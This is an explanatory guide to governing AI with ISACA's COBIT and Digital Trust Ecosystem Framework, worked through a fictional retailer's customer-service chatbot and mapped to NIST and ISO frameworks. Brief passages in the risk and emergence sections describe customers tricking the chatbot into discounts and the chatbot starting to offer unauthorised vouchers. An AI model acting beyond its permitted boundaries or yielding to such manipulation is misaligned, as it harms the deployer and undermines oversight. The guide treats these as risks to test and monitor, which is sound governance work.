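# Governing AI with ISACA's COBIT and Digital Trust Ecosystem Framework

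## What COBIT and the Digital Trust Ecosystem Framework are

COBIT and the Digital Trust Ecosystem Framework (DTEF) are two general frameworks that organisations can use to govern artificial intelligence. COBIT covers the governance and management of an organisation's information and technology. The DTEF covers what makes an organisation's digital dealings trustworthy to its staff, customers and suppliers. Neither began as an AI framework. The case for using them on AI is that boards already need a way to decide who is accountable for a technology and how much risk it may carry, and AI systems require the same decisions but make them harder.

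Both frameworks come from ISACA, a non-profit professional association that started in 1969 as a body for auditors of computer systems. ISACA now reports 200,000 members in more than 190 countries, who work in IT audit, governance, privacy, risk and cybersecurity. It earns part of its income by selling them and their employers professional certifications, shorter certificates, conferences, team training and appraisals under CMMI, a model for rating how mature an organisation's processes are. It also sells the framework publications, including a 302-page volume on the objectives of COBIT 2019. An organisation that adopts COBIT for its AI systems is likely to buy ISACA's books and courses, so ISACA's advice to adopt it deserves the same caution as any vendor's.

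### How COBIT 2019 works

ISACA published the first COBIT in 1996. COBIT 5 followed in 2012 and COBIT 2019, despite its name, in 2018. COBIT 7 replaced COBIT 2019 in November 2026, but most published advice on AI still uses the structure and codes of COBIT 2019, so this section describes that version first.

COBIT 2019 separates governance from management. The board, or an equivalent top body, governs by evaluating options, setting direction and monitoring results. Management plans, builds and runs activities within that direction. CIO Index's *What Is COBIT?*, a guide for technology executives, warns that if the two are merged, one group does the work, judges whether the direction still makes sense and declares its own performance adequate. In the guide's hypothetical AI case, a technology team maps a large set of controls to COBIT and reports 95 percent of them complete, but nobody has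 made governance decisions such as how much model risk the company will accept, which executive owns an automated decision, or when a use of AI must stop.

The working units of COBIT 2019 are its 40 objectives, which fall into five domains. Only the first domain belongs to governance.

| Domain | Objectives | Subject matter |
|---|---|---|
| EDM: Evaluate, Direct and Monitor | 5 | The board's own work, including value, risk and resources |
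| APO: Align, Plan and Organise | 14 | Strategy, architecture, budgets, staff, suppliers, risk, security, data |
| BAI: Build, Acquire and Implement | 11 | Programmes and projects, requirements, new systems, change |
| DSS: Deliver, Service and Support | 6 | Daily operations, incidents, continuity, security services |
| MEA: Monitor, Evaluate and Assess | 4 | Performance, internal control, compliance, assurance |

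Three of the 40 were new in 2018. First Reference's *The ISACA has traded in COBIT 5 for COBIT 2019* lists them as managed data (APO14), managed projects (BAI11) and managed assurance (MEA04). The word "managed" is deliberate. ISACA's *COBIT 2019 and COBIT 5 Comparison* points out that COBIT 5 used "manage" as an instruction for each matter, while COBIT 2019 names the state organisations should reach.

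One example of an objective is managed risk (APO12), which aims to continually identify, assess and reduce technology risk within limits that the organisation's leaders have set. Setting those limits is a separate governance objective, EDM03, so COBIT divides responsibility for risk between the board and management.

Every objective has seven components. The first is a process, which for APO12 has six practices: staff collect data on risks, analyse them, keep a profile of them, report them to decision-makers, draw up a portfolio of actions, and respond when something goes wrong. Each practice is divided into activities concrete enough for an auditor to look for. The second component, organisational structures, is a chart of the roles responsible and accountable for each practice. The third, information, lists what each practice needs from elsewhere and what it passes on. The other four are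 policies (for APO12, a risk policy for the whole enterprise), skills, culture and behaviour, and supporting services and tools such as risk analysis software.

COBIT 2019 has seven components because a process can exist on paper and achieve nothing. CIO Index gives the example of a review board for new system designs that has a documented procedure but lacks the authority to stop a project and the expertise to challenge one. This is probably the most useful idea in COBIT 2019 for governing AI, since an organisation can easily set up a committee that cannot judge a model, and the problem is hard to spot from the committee's minutes.

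No organisation has to pursue all 40 objectives equally. COBIT 2019 offers two ways of choosing among them. One is the goals cascade, which leads from the needs of stakeholders to 13 enterprise goals, from those to 13 "alignment goals" for information and technology, and from those to objectives. The other is a set of 11 design factors, features of the organisation that raise or lower the priority of each objective:

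- enterprise strategy, enterprise goals, risk profile and current technology-related issues, which fix the initial scope;
- threat landscape, compliance requirements, role of IT, sourcing model, implementation methods, technology adoption strategy and enterprise size, which refine it.

The design workflow has four steps. The organisation studies its context and strategy, determines an initial scope, refines that scope, and then resolves conflicts and settles the design. ISACA supplies a spreadsheet for the arithmetic. For the risk profile, the user rates the impact and likelihood of 19 categories of risk, each on a five-point scale. The spreadsheet multiplies those ratings by weights for how much each objective matters to each category, and compares the result with a baseline. Each objective gets a score between -100 and +100, where a positive score means that it matters more to this organisation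 than to the baseline one. The scores are less exact than they look, because both the ratings and the weights are judgements, but they are useful because a colleague who disagrees with the outcome can see which rating produced it.

The last piece is the capability level, a rating from 0 to 5 of how well a process works. At level 0 the process is incomplete, and at level 1 it achieves its purpose to some degree. Level 2 adds managed and controlled performance, level 3 a defined standard practice, level 4 quantitative measurement and level 5 continuous improvement. COBIT 2019 assigns these levels to individual activities, so an assessor can start from what people do. ISACA's *Impressions From Delivering COBIT 2019 Foundation Training for Auditors* illustrates the method with practice MEA04.05, which concerns the work programme for an assurance review, and describes the return of clear criteria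 for each level as welcome.

Level 5 is not a sensible target for every objective. CIO Index advises organisations to set the target by the objective's importance, the consequences of failure and the cost of improving. It also warns that a capability score does not prove benefit, because a company may run its risk process very reliably and still make poor decisions about risk.

### What COBIT 7 changed

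ISACA launched COBIT 7 in November 2026. It opened the announcement with fears about humanity's future under AI and with failures of ageing technology that ground aircraft, and concluded from these that "the cost of weak governance is impossible to ignore". The changes are more modest than that opening. *COBIT 7 adds AI risk scenarios to ISACA's governance framework* (Pogorelec, 2026) has the fullest list, and most of it concerns how an organisation selects and assesses its objectives.

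The design workflow now has three steps instead of four, and the activities in each step have changed. ISACA has added two design factors, "Organizational Health Context" and "Information/Data Management Strategies", which makes 13 if it kept all the earlier ones. The revised scoring shows whether a design factor concerns the organisation's future or its present situation. This distinction was easy to miss in COBIT 2019, which counted a plan to adopt a technology and an existing problem with it toward the same total.

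ISACA has made three changes to this design stage to account for AI. It has added AI risk scenarios to the risk profile, updated the factor for implementation methods to take account of AI and cloud computing, and included AI in its examples of technology-related issues. The new risk scenarios probably matter most. None of the 19 risk categories in COBIT 2019 was about AI, so an organisation worried about a model's errors had to enter them under a heading such as software failures or data management. Now that AI has its own scenarios, it can directly affect which objectives take priority. The size of that effect depends on which scenarios ISACA chose and which objectives it linked them to, and Pogorelec's list gives no detail on either.

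A new module for performance management and assessment provides guidance, instructional videos and downloadable tools at three levels of assessment, which are different from the capability levels from 0 to 5. Users can adapt a toolkit to their own goals, and it provides a suggested achievement level for each objective based on their design inputs. The charts of organisational structures are now arranged by role instead of by task, which should make it easier for a chief risk officer, for example, to find their duties. The whole framework is on a new digital platform.

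Little has been published about COBIT 7's objectives. Pogorelec reports that ISACA expanded the activities within their processes, and the summary of the announcement from ISACA (2026) mentions "updated" objectives. Neither source gives the number of objectives or names one specific to AI, and COBIT 2019 had no AI-specific objective. It is therefore unsafe to assume that COBIT 7 still has 40 objectives or that it contains a ready-made procedure for governing a model. Judging by the published material, COBIT 7 helps an organisation notice that AI should change its priorities. Unless the expanded activities cover it, the organisation will still have to work out most of what managed risk means for a particular AI system.

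### The Digital Trust Ecosystem Framework

The DTEF is concerned with why anyone should trust an organisation when they deal with it digitally, whereas COBIT is concerned with how the organisation should direct its technology. ISACA uses "digital trust" to mean confidence in the integrity of the relationships, interactions and transactions between providers and consumers in a digital ecosystem. A customer who types a medical question into an insurer's chatbot has to trust the software, the staff who configured it and the company that decides what happens to the question afterwards.

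The framework has four nodes: people, process, technology and organisation. Each of the six pairs of nodes has a domain that describes the link between the two. ISACA took this structure from its earlier Business Model for Information Security, which had the same four nodes and six connections.

| DTEF domain | Nodes it links | What the link concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | Organisation and people | Shared beliefs and habits, and what the organisation rewards |
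| Direct and Monitor | Organisation and process | How leaders steer the work and check on it |
| Architecture | Organisation and technology | How the organisation's systems fit together and serve its aims |
| Emergence | People and process | Ways of working that develop without anyone's planning them |
| Human Factors | People and technology | How people understand, use and misuse a system |
| Enabling and Support | Process and technology | How technology supports a process, and the upkeep it needs in return |

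Emergence, the least familiar of the DTEF's six domains, covers practices that develop without anyone designing them. Suppose a company approves one AI assistant for its staff, but it is slow, so employees begin pasting customer records into a public chatbot. No procedure mentions this practice, yet it may affect customers' trust more than anything in the written policy. Because the DTEF gives such behaviour its own domain, a reviewer is less likely to assume that staff follow the official process.

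Below the domains, the framework is a hierarchy much like COBIT's. Each domain contains trust factors, the main actions an organisation should take in that domain. Each trust factor is divided into practices, and each practice into activities. A reviewer can therefore start with a broad concern, such as how people use a system, and work down to a specific activity to check whether staff do it.

ISACA set out the DTEF in a 2022 text and launched it as a product in March 2024. It was still part of ISACA's range in 2026, when the website listed a Digital Trust Ecosystem Framework Foundation Certificate. ISACA's audit framework, revised in February 2026, also brings digital trust concepts into the planning, fieldwork and reporting of an audit. The DTEF is much newer than COBIT and has a far shorter record of use.

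ISACA presents COBIT and the DTEF as complements, though they overlap. It describes COBIT as a framework for governing and managing enterprise information and technology, and the DTEF as covering the wider set of relationships on which trust depends, with the consumer's view prominent among them. But COBIT 2019 also starts from stakeholders' needs, includes relevant third parties in its scope, and counts culture and skills among its seven components. The DTEF also has a domain called "Direct and Monitor", while COBIT's governance domain is called "Evaluate, Direct and Monitor". An organisation that applied both frameworks in full would duplicate a good deal of work.

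In practice, COBIT and the DTEF differ in emphasis. COBIT provides a method for deciding which objectives to prioritize, named roles, and a scale for assessing processes. The DTEF focuses on how people, technology and procedures affect one another, which a list of processes tends to hide. For an AI system, COBIT is better suited to establishing who must approve it, and the DTEF to examining how customers and staff will behave once it is running.

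### ISACA's turn to AI

ISACA began applying COBIT to AI almost as soon as COBIT 2019 appeared. Its 2018 white paper, *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, proposed the new version as a starting point for auditors and directed them more to the governance and controls around an AI system than to the algorithm itself. That was a reasonable place to start for auditors without training in machine learning, but it leaves open whether sound controls can make up for a model that nobody in the organization understands.

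Two further papers extended the approach to organisations in general. *Using the Digital Trust Ecosystem Framework to Achieve Trustworthy AI* came out in 2024, the year the DTEF was launched, and *Leveraging COBIT for Effective AI System Governance* followed in 2025. ISACA promoted the COBIT paper with *Six Reasons to Leverage COBIT for AI Systems Governance*, which calls COBIT the "long-time gold standard" of its field and "uniquely positioned" to deal with the problems of AI, including ethics, accountability, transparency and compliance. COBIT's long history partly supports "gold standard", but "uniquely positioned" is harder to accept because NIST, the US standards agency, and ISO, the international standards body, have both published frameworks written for AI from the start.

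ISACA now also offers AI credentials for audit (AAIA), security management (AAISM), risk (AAIR) and governance (AAIG). Maundrill (2026) reports on the last of these in *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow*. There is a clear market for them. In *Inside ISACA’s race to help its members stay current*, Shepherd (2026) reports from ISACA's European conference in Munich on security and governance professionals who must work ever faster just to keep up. The guidance available to these professionals also lags, since all three white papers predate COBIT 7. Anyone who follows their advice on COBIT is therefore working with the objectives and design factors of COBIT 2019.

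## How to apply the two frameworks to an AI system

Suppose a retailer with 2,000 employees wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about orders, deliveries and refunds. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to answer in ordinary language. The retailer rents the model from a supplier, so the supplier is the developer (the organisation that trains the model) and the retailer is the deployer (the organisation that uses it). The chatbot can look up an order and explain the refund policy, but an employee must approve every refund. The company and its figures are fictional.

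ISACA has published two similar examples, also hypothetical. *Leveraging COBIT for Effective AI System Governance*, its 2025 white paper, describes a global e-commerce company that plans to introduce AI customer service. Its 2024 paper on AI and the DTEF discusses a customer-service chatbot. The objectives, codes and calculations below are from COBIT 2019. A retailer that has moved to COBIT 7 should start from that version's new AI risk scenarios and three-step workflow.

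### Applying COBIT 2019

The retailer begins by deciding what its governance should cover. A company can use ISACA's COBIT 2019 Design Guide for a whole enterprise or a single business unit, and it can skip steps that are irrelevant to its concern. For the chatbot, the scope should include the software, the supplier's model, the policy documents that the answers draw on, and the employees who take over difficult conversations.

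The chatbot also needs an owner. ISACA considers the lack of clear ownership the most critical gap in AI governance. The e-commerce company in its example sets up a board-level steering committee and a RACI chart, which shows who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. IT managers handle the technical side, compliance and privacy officers monitor the use of personal data, and customer service leaders report on performance, but none of them is accountable for what the AI tells customers. The retailer should give that duty to one executive, probably the head of customer service, who has the authority to switch the chatbot off. It can test whether the chatbot has a clear owner by asking three managers who could take it offline tonight and checking whether they give the same name.

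The next step is to consider the design factors, including sourcing, which is important here. For a company that relies on cloud services, the COBIT 2019 tables give the maximum weight of 4 to service agreements (APO09) and vendors (APO10). ISACA advises companies to use only the factors they need and to replace the sample data in the design spreadsheet with their own. A retailer that leaves the sample data in place will get the same ratings as a fresh download, which reflect the priorities of an imaginary company.

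The COBIT paper's most useful material for the risk profile is a table of five AI risk categories, each with two example scenarios. The retailer can adapt these scenarios to its own chatbot.

| ISACA's risk category | ISACA's examples, in brief | Possible form in the retailer's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical usage | Bias; unintended consequences | Customers who write poor English get worse help |
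| Policy and governance | No accountability; breach of rules in other countries | Nobody takes responsibility for a false promise of a refund |
| Technology and infrastructure | Wrong outputs; manipulated inputs | The chatbot misstates the refund period, or a customer tricks it into offering a discount |
| Operational and organisational | Overreliance on AI; poor fit with strategy | Employees approve refunds from the chatbot's summary without opening the order |
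| Emerging and strategic | Harmful generated content; adverse court rulings | An offensive answer spreads online, or a court holds the retailer to the chatbot's promise |

In the COBIT 2019 spreadsheet, the retailer has to list a wrong answer from the AI system under software failures. It also has to add a leak of customer data to its list, because ISACA's ten AI scenarios cover privacy only in terms of breaking regulations.

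### A worked priority calculation

This example uses the COBIT 2019 method with invented inputs. It scores two risks by multiplying impact by likelihood, each rated from 1 to 5. The retailer expects wrong answers about refunds to be costly and common, so it rates them 4 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which gives 16. It rates a data leak 3 for impact, because the chatbot has no access to payment details, and 2 for likelihood, which gives 6. The baseline company used for comparison has ratings of 3 and 3 for each risk, which gives 9.

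Each objective has a weight from 0 to 4 for each risk, which shows how much it helps control that risk. Here BAI03, which covers building and testing a system, has a weight of 4 for wrong answers and 1 for data leaks. DSS05, which covers security services, has a weight of 1 for wrong answers and 4 for data leaks.

| Objective | Retailer's score | Baseline score | Difference, rounded to nearest 5% |
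|---|---|---|---|
| BAI03, managed solutions identification and build | 4 × 16 + 1 × 6 = 70 | 4 × 9 + 1 × 9 = 45 | +55 |
| DSS05, managed security services | 1 × 16 + 4 × 6 = 40 | 1 × 9 + 4 × 9 = 45 | -10 |

The ratings have raised the priority of testing and slightly lowered that of security. If a colleague persuades the retailer to rate the likelihood of a leak at 4, that one change moves DSS05 from -10 to +40, so it helps to record the reason for each rating. Security Magazine's *Assess cyber risk using the COBIT2019 framework* recommends showing management both the worst case and the most probable one, which would reveal such a disagreement.

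If the retailer had given both risks 5 and 5, both objectives would have scored +180, and the calculation would not have helped choose between them. Cautious managers can easily make this mistake because they don't want to be the one who called a risk minor. It shows up as a results chart with bars of nearly equal length. ISACA's design guidance recommends a clear spread of ratings and no more than three to five top enterprise goals.

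The full spreadsheet repeats the calculation for all 19 risk categories, combines the result with those for the other design factors, and rescales the total so that the largest score is 100. Management then chooses the final list of objectives. A manageable list for one chatbot would be EDM01 for accountability, EDM03 for risk limits, APO10 for the supplier, BAI03 for testing, DSS02 for incidents and MEA01 for monitoring. Management should not simply copy the 19 objectives, out of 40, that ISACA links to AI by name in the COBIT paper. That list is too long for one chatbot and omits APO10, on vendors, which matters greatly to a company that rents its model.

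### From priorities to capability gaps

The scores can also suggest how well each process should work. *Defining Target Capability Levels in COBIT 2019*, an ISACA article by Joao Souza Neto and two colleagues, reproduces the rule from ISACA's worked example of a manufacturer. An objective with a score of 75 or more gets a target of level 4, at least 50 gets level 3, at least 25 gets level 2, and anything lower gets level 1.

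If +55 were the final score for BAI03, the retailer would aim for level 3 and then find out what its staff do now. Suppose two employees tried the chatbot for an afternoon before launch and corrected the mistakes they noticed. That is level 1, two levels below the target, because the work achieved something but was incomplete and informal. To reach level 2, the retailer needs a basic but complete set of tests. To reach level 3, it must turn them into a standard procedure that staff follow whenever the chatbot changes.

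The rule works badly for DSS05, which covers security services. Its score of -10 gives a target of level 1, which is far too low for a retailer that holds customers' data. The score reflects two chatbot risks, but the security team protects the whole company. If that team already works at level 3, it should stay there.

Souza Neto and colleagues object to the rule for a related reason, which is that processes depend on one another. In the manufacturer's case, internal control (MEA02) received a target of only 2, although it supplies information to all six of the highest-scoring objectives they examined. They propose working upwards from level 2 and asking how fully the company needs to perform each activity. The target is the last level at which the company needs every activity to be at least largely achieved. This takes longer than reading a target off a score, but it is probably worth the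 time for half a dozen objectives.

### Dividing the work across the chatbot's life

ISACA assigns one COBIT 2019 domain to each stage of an AI system's life. During design, under Evaluate, Direct and Monitor, the retailer's board decides what the chatbot is for and how much risk it may carry. For example, the board could decide that no more than 1 in 200 sampled answers about refunds may be wrong, and that the chatbot's owner must suspend refund answers if the rate goes above 1 in 50. Testers can check the chatbot against these limits, but not against a general statement such as "We have a low appetite for AI risk."

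Development falls under COBIT's Align, Plan and Organise domain. ISACA includes policies on data, security and compliance here, and considers them just as important for companies that buy their AI. The e-commerce company in ISACA's use case regularly retrains its model and audits the training data, but a retailer that rents a model can seldom do either. It can still correct the policy documents and instructions given to the chatbot, and negotiate a contract that requires the supplier to announce changes to the model.

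Deployment falls under Build, Acquire and Implement, which includes testing and change control. ISACA cites practice BAI03.06 for checking that the model's answers are accurate, free of bias and in line with the company's service standards. The retailer might write 300 questions with agreed answers, including misspelled questions and attempts to trick the model into giving a discount, and run them before launch and after every update. It should write them during design, because if it takes ISACA's sequence literally and leaves testing until deployment, it will have signed the contract before it discovers what the model gets wrong.

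Once the chatbot is running, the Deliver, Service and Support domain covers incidents, security and continuity. An employee who spots a false answer needs somewhere to report it, and customers need another way to reach the company when the chatbot is down. Under Monitor, Evaluate and Assess, the company then compares the results with the board's limits. The board has to see those results too, since its governance work continues after the design stage.

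A company can produce documents for every stage without asking the chatbot a single question. ISACA's use case makes this too easy because it describes policies, committees and training in some detail but gives no test set, pass mark or example of a failed answer. To check quickly whether the chatbot was tested, a reviewer can ask for its last ten wrong answers and what the company changed as a result. A test report with no failures, dates or model version is a bad sign.

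The standards committee of ISACA's Tokyo chapter took a similar view of the COBIT paper in *AI ガバナンスに関する情報提供* ("Information on AI governance", 2025). It found the table of risk categories useful in practice and praised the e-commerce case for connecting theory with practice. It also said that parts of the paper seem abstract as guidance on AI because COBIT applies to information technology in general. The committee wanted more concrete descriptions and examples of the goals and governance methods for each stage.

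ISACA's general position, set out before that review, is that the framework is meant to be generic. Stefanie Grijp, a consultant who helped develop COBIT 2019, wrote for ISACA that any implementation needs tailoring before it is fit for purpose. The COBIT paper also says that AI risks may require "significant customization". This is a fair defence of a framework that has to serve banks, hospitals and retailers, but it only partly answers the complaint. The design workflow helps a company choose among objectives, but someone still has to work out how to test a chatbot well, and a company new to AI is the least able to do that.

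### Applying the DTEF

The DTEF starts with the people who have to trust the chatbot. For AI projects, ISACA sets out 22 tasks in five phases, with a sixth phase for governance and oversight that underlies the other five.

In the first phase, understanding the business environment, the retailer decides what it wants from AI and identifies what could go wrong and which of its products and services use AI. ISACA sensibly warns that not everything should be automated. For example, the retailer might decide to have a person handle all reports of injuries from its products.

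In the second phase, understanding the digital environment, the retailer mostly takes an inventory of its AI systems, stakeholders, suppliers and the ways customers will interact with the chatbot. Purchase records are not enough for this because, as ISACA points out, much AI arrives through updates to existing software or connections to other companies' services, and employees may use public tools without permission. The retailer can check the inventory by interviewing ten call-centre workers to see whether they use any tool that is not on it.

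The retailer then develops a digital trust strategy, with trust goals, a map of its AI systems and a business case. In the fourth phase, plan and implement, ISACA has companies assign owners to the steps of the project plan. This is late if nobody has been in charge until then, but a retailer that has already named an owner under COBIT avoids the problem.

The fifth phase is to monitor, measure and improve, after which the cycle starts again. If the retailer measures only the share of conversations that end without involving a human employee, a chatbot that wrongly refuses refunds will score well, because some customers will give up. The retailer should also track complaints, because a rise in both is a warning sign.

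The governance phase runs throughout. Its three tasks are to adopt AI governance, keep a register of AI risks, and connect this work to the company's existing governance, risk and compliance arrangements. If the register has not changed since launch, it is probably not in use.

### What the DTEF adds for the chatbot

Some of the DTEF repeats COBIT. The trust factor DM.03, manage risk, has nearly the same purpose as COBIT 2019's APO12. Its activities include naming risk owners and setting a risk appetite. The retailer should do this once and use the result for both frameworks. DM.06 adds more to the COBIT paper, since one of its activities is to find and list the contracts that govern external relationships. For the chatbot, that means knowing what the supplier may do with customers' conversations and how much notice it must give before it changes the model.

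The Culture and Human Factors domains cover the people who run the chatbot and the people who use it. For activity CU.02.02.6, which involves giving outside stakeholders information at the right level of detail, ISACA suggests a page of frequently asked questions about the AI's purpose, use and governance. ISACA also recommends letting people rate how much they trust the results. A simple rating button would be enough, as long as someone reviews the low ratings.

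The most valuable addition is in the Emergence domain. ISACA advises companies to define an AI system's expected boundaries, consider possible deviations and foreseeable misuse, monitor the system's emergent behaviour, and make adjustments to keep trust at an acceptable level. The corresponding trust factor, EM.02, covers detecting and managing emergence in processes and among people.

The retailer could fit the chatbot's boundaries on one page. The chatbot may discuss orders, deliveries and refund policy. It may not promise a refund, offer a discount, reveal another customer's details or give safety advice about a product. Each week an employee reads a random sample of 200 conversations, plus all those with low ratings, and records every breach. If the chatbot begins to offer vouchers to customers who threaten to leave, the reviewer can check this against a written rule, and the owner can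 change the instructions or remove the feature.

The sample should also cover how people use the chatbot. Customers may share a phrase that gets them a better offer, and call-centre staff may start to copy the chatbot's answers without checking them. Neither is a software fault, so testing the model before launch would probably miss both. Applying the DTEF is most likely to reveal gaps in the COBIT work in this area.

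ISACA's advice on emergence lacks detail. It refers readers to practice EM.02.01 "and all its associated activities" but does not describe those activities in the paper. It also does not say how many conversations to read, how to recognise a deviation nobody anticipated, or how much deviation is too much. The figure of 200 above is invented, and a real retailer would have to choose its own based on its traffic and the harm a bad answer could do.

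There is also little evidence that the DTEF improves AI systems in practice. Two official catalogues list it, but neither endorses it. DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, on the UK government's website, warns that inclusion is not a government endorsement. Its DTEF entry is labelled "Case study from ISACA" and describes the framework's benefits in ISACA's terms, with no named user or measured result. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, repeats much of the same text in its own catalogue. It describes the tools there as "not vetted or endorsed", and its DTEF page lists no use cases.

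## How to map the work to NIST and ISO and check it

The retailer now has a short list of COBIT objectives, an executive who owns the chatbot, and a page of rules on what the chatbot may say. A business customer or an insurer may still ask whether the company follows the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) or ISO/IEC 42001. The retailer can use a crosswalk, a table that matches the items of one framework to those of another, to see how much of its existing work counts toward either one, but it needs an audit to find out whether that work is any good.

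### The NIST AI RMF

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (AI RMF, January 2023) is for voluntary use by organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. It has four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and culture across the whole organisation. The other three can apply to a single system. Map establishes its context and risks, Measure assesses and tracks those risks, and Manage deals with them. The functions break down into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each of which describes an outcome and leaves the organisation to decide how to achieve it. For example, the outcome in Measure 2.4 is that someone monitors the system's functionality and behaviour in production.

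ISACA's COBIT paper describes the AI RMF as a framework for managing "cyberrisk", which is much too narrow. Only one of the 13 subcategories on evaluating a system covers security and resilience, while others cover safety, privacy, fairness and environmental impact. A retailer that relied on ISACA's description might hand the whole framework to its security team.

Version 1.0 was still current in early December 2026, but NIST is revising it. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The subcategories on diverse teams (Govern 3.1 and Map 1.2) look most likely to change, so any crosswalk should state which version it uses. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page also has a July 2024 profile for generative AI, which is relevant to a chatbot, and an April 2026 concept note for a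 profile on critical infrastructure. NIST now files its AI work under its *Super intelligence* (2017) topic page, although the framework has kept its name.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10:

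| Clause | What the organisation has to do |
|---|---|
| 4 | Understand its context and decide what the management system covers |
| 5 | Secure leadership, adopt an AI policy and assign roles |
| 6 | Plan how to assess and treat risks, assess impacts on people and society, and set objectives |
| 7 | Provide resources, competent staff, communication and controlled documents |
| 8 | Carry out the risk and impact assessments |
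| 9 | Monitor results, run internal audits and hold management reviews |
| 10 | Correct failures and keep improving |

Annex A adds 38 controls on topics such as suppliers, data quality and event logs, and Annex B gives guidance on each control under the same number. An organisation compares its own controls with those in Annex A, then records in a "statement of applicability" which ones it has included or left out and why.

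Unlike the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation get a certificate from an independent certification body. The certificate covers the management system within a stated scope, so the retailer could earn one for its warehouse forecasting and leave out the chatbot. A customer who cares about the chatbot should ask for the scope and the statement of applicability as well as the certificate.

These differences affect where a company should start. COBIT produces a governance design, with priorities, accountable people and target capability levels. NIST's free AI RMF lists risk outcomes the retailer can check that design against. ISO/IEC 42001 produces a management system that outsiders can certify, which is probably worth the cost only if customers or regulators want the certificate.

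### Which crosswalks exist

NIST hosts a crosswalk from the AI RMF to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It lists the matching clauses and Annex B items for every subcategory, and all 38 controls appear somewhere in it. It is a useful index, but it labels some items inconsistently. Item B.2.2 is "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another, and B.3.2 is "AI roles and responsibilities" in one row and "Management review inputs" elsewhere. The crosswalk gives only the titles of the ISO items, so users have to buy the standard to see what each one requires.

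NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page describes its list as submissions from users of the AI RMF, and cautions that a listing does not imply that either document fully covers the other. The crosswalks are therefore not official statements of equivalence, even though NIST (2023) calls alignment with international standards a top priority for its AI work.

Searches up to early December 2026 found no public ISACA crosswalk from COBIT 2019 or COBIT 7 to the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. The list of COBIT 7 changes reported by Pogorelec doesn't mention one. The published mappings of COBIT 2019 concern cybersecurity. ISACA has mapped it to version 1.1 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which is separate from the AI RMF. CIS's *Controls v8.1 Mapping to ISACA COBIT 19* covers a list of security safeguards, and the UK government's *Mapping cyber governance code to ISACA COBIT-19* covers a code of practice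 for boards. The UK document describes itself as illustrative and not authoritative. Software vendors also publish comparison tables, but a table isn't evidence of a match unless it names the person who compared the texts and the versions used. The retailer will therefore have to make its own crosswalk.

### Building a crosswalk for the chatbot

NIST has published a mapping method that was designed for cybersecurity and privacy but is easy to adapt. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) recommends that mappers write down the mapping's purpose, choose a way to describe relationships, and then evaluate each pair of items. It criticizes many mappings for linking two items without indicating whether they are equivalent, whether they overlap, or whether one is a prerequisite for the other. The crosswalk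 from the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001 has this fault.

The retailer must also choose a unit of comparison. A crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to AI risk management, compares whole NIST functions, so all of Govern is a single row. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, on impact assessment, compares categories. Both crosswalks are quick to read but too coarse to test. Subcategories suit the chatbot better because an auditor can ask for evidence of a single outcome.

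Most of the relationships can be settled by asking whether the retailer could do what the ISO or COBIT item requires and still miss the NIST outcome. If it couldn't, the match is full, and the two items are equal for this purpose. If it could, the match is partial, unless the item contributes nothing recognisable to the outcome, in which case there is no match.

The table below applies this test to six subcategories. The ISO items come from the crosswalk that NIST hosts. The COBIT column is an unofficial match made for this example. All the ratings are judgements based on the items' titles and general purpose, so a reviewer should read the full text before relying on the ratings.

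| AI RMF 1.0 outcome | ISO items and rating | COBIT 2019 (unofficial) and rating | Evidence to request | Gap to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.6: inventory of AI systems | B.4.2 to B.4.6, resources: partial | BAI09, managed assets: partial | Dated inventory, checked against staff interviews | AI features that arrive in software updates |
| Govern 1.7: safe decommissioning | B.6.2.6, operation and monitoring: none | BAI09, managed assets: partial | Retirement plan and a trial shutdown | Stored conversations and unfinished refund requests |
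| Govern 2.3: executives take responsibility for AI risk decisions | 5.1, 5.2 and 9.3, leadership, policy and review: full | EDM03, ensured risk optimisation: full | Signed risk limits and minutes | None |
| Govern 6.1: policies on third-party risks, including intellectual property | B.10.2 and B.10.3, responsibilities and suppliers: partial | APO10, managed vendors: partial | Supplier policy, contract and notices of model changes | Rights in the text that the model produces |
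| Measure 2.4: monitoring in production | 9.1, B.6.2.6 and B.6.2.8, monitoring and event logs: full | MEA01, managed performance and conformance monitoring: partial | Weekly reviews and event logs | COBIT targets that cover uptime but not answers |
| Manage 2.4: ability to deactivate a system that departs from its intended use | B.6.1.3, B.6.2.7, B.8.2 and B.9.4, design, documentation and intended use: partial | DSS02, managed service requests and incidents: partial | Named person and a timed drill | Authority to act outside office hours |

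The 12 comparisons give three full matches, eight partial matches and one missing match. ISO/IEC 42001 has two full, three partial and one missing, and COBIT 2019 has one full and five partial. COBIT has no missing matches because its objectives are so broad that almost any outcome fits partly under one of them. A compliance dashboard that counted partial matches as covered would show COBIT at 100 percent.

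The rows on inventory and decommissioning show why the rating matters, because both would look complete without it. For Govern 1.6, on inventory, the ISO items concern the data, tools, computing power and people behind an AI system. The retailer could document all of these for the chatbot and still not know that its marketing team uses another AI tool. For Govern 1.7, on decommissioning, the only ISO item listed is about operating and monitoring a system, and its title doesn't mention retiring one.

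Even a full match shows only that two documents call for the same thing. Suppose the retailer's contract requires the supplier to give 30 days' notice before changing the model. That clause supports Govern 6.1, B.10.3 and APO10, so the retailer can cite it in all three columns. If the supplier changes the model without notice and nobody at the retailer detects the change, the control has failed in all three frameworks. The auditor needs to see the notices, compare their dates with the model's version history, and find out what staff did when one arrived.

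### ISACA's AI Audit Toolkit

ISACA sells an Artificial Intelligence Audit Toolkit for this next stage. The toolkit is a set of spreadsheets containing a library of AI controls taken from selected frameworks and law. At launch it cost $49 for members and $99 for others. ISACA conceded in the announcement that there was no single standard method for auditing AI.

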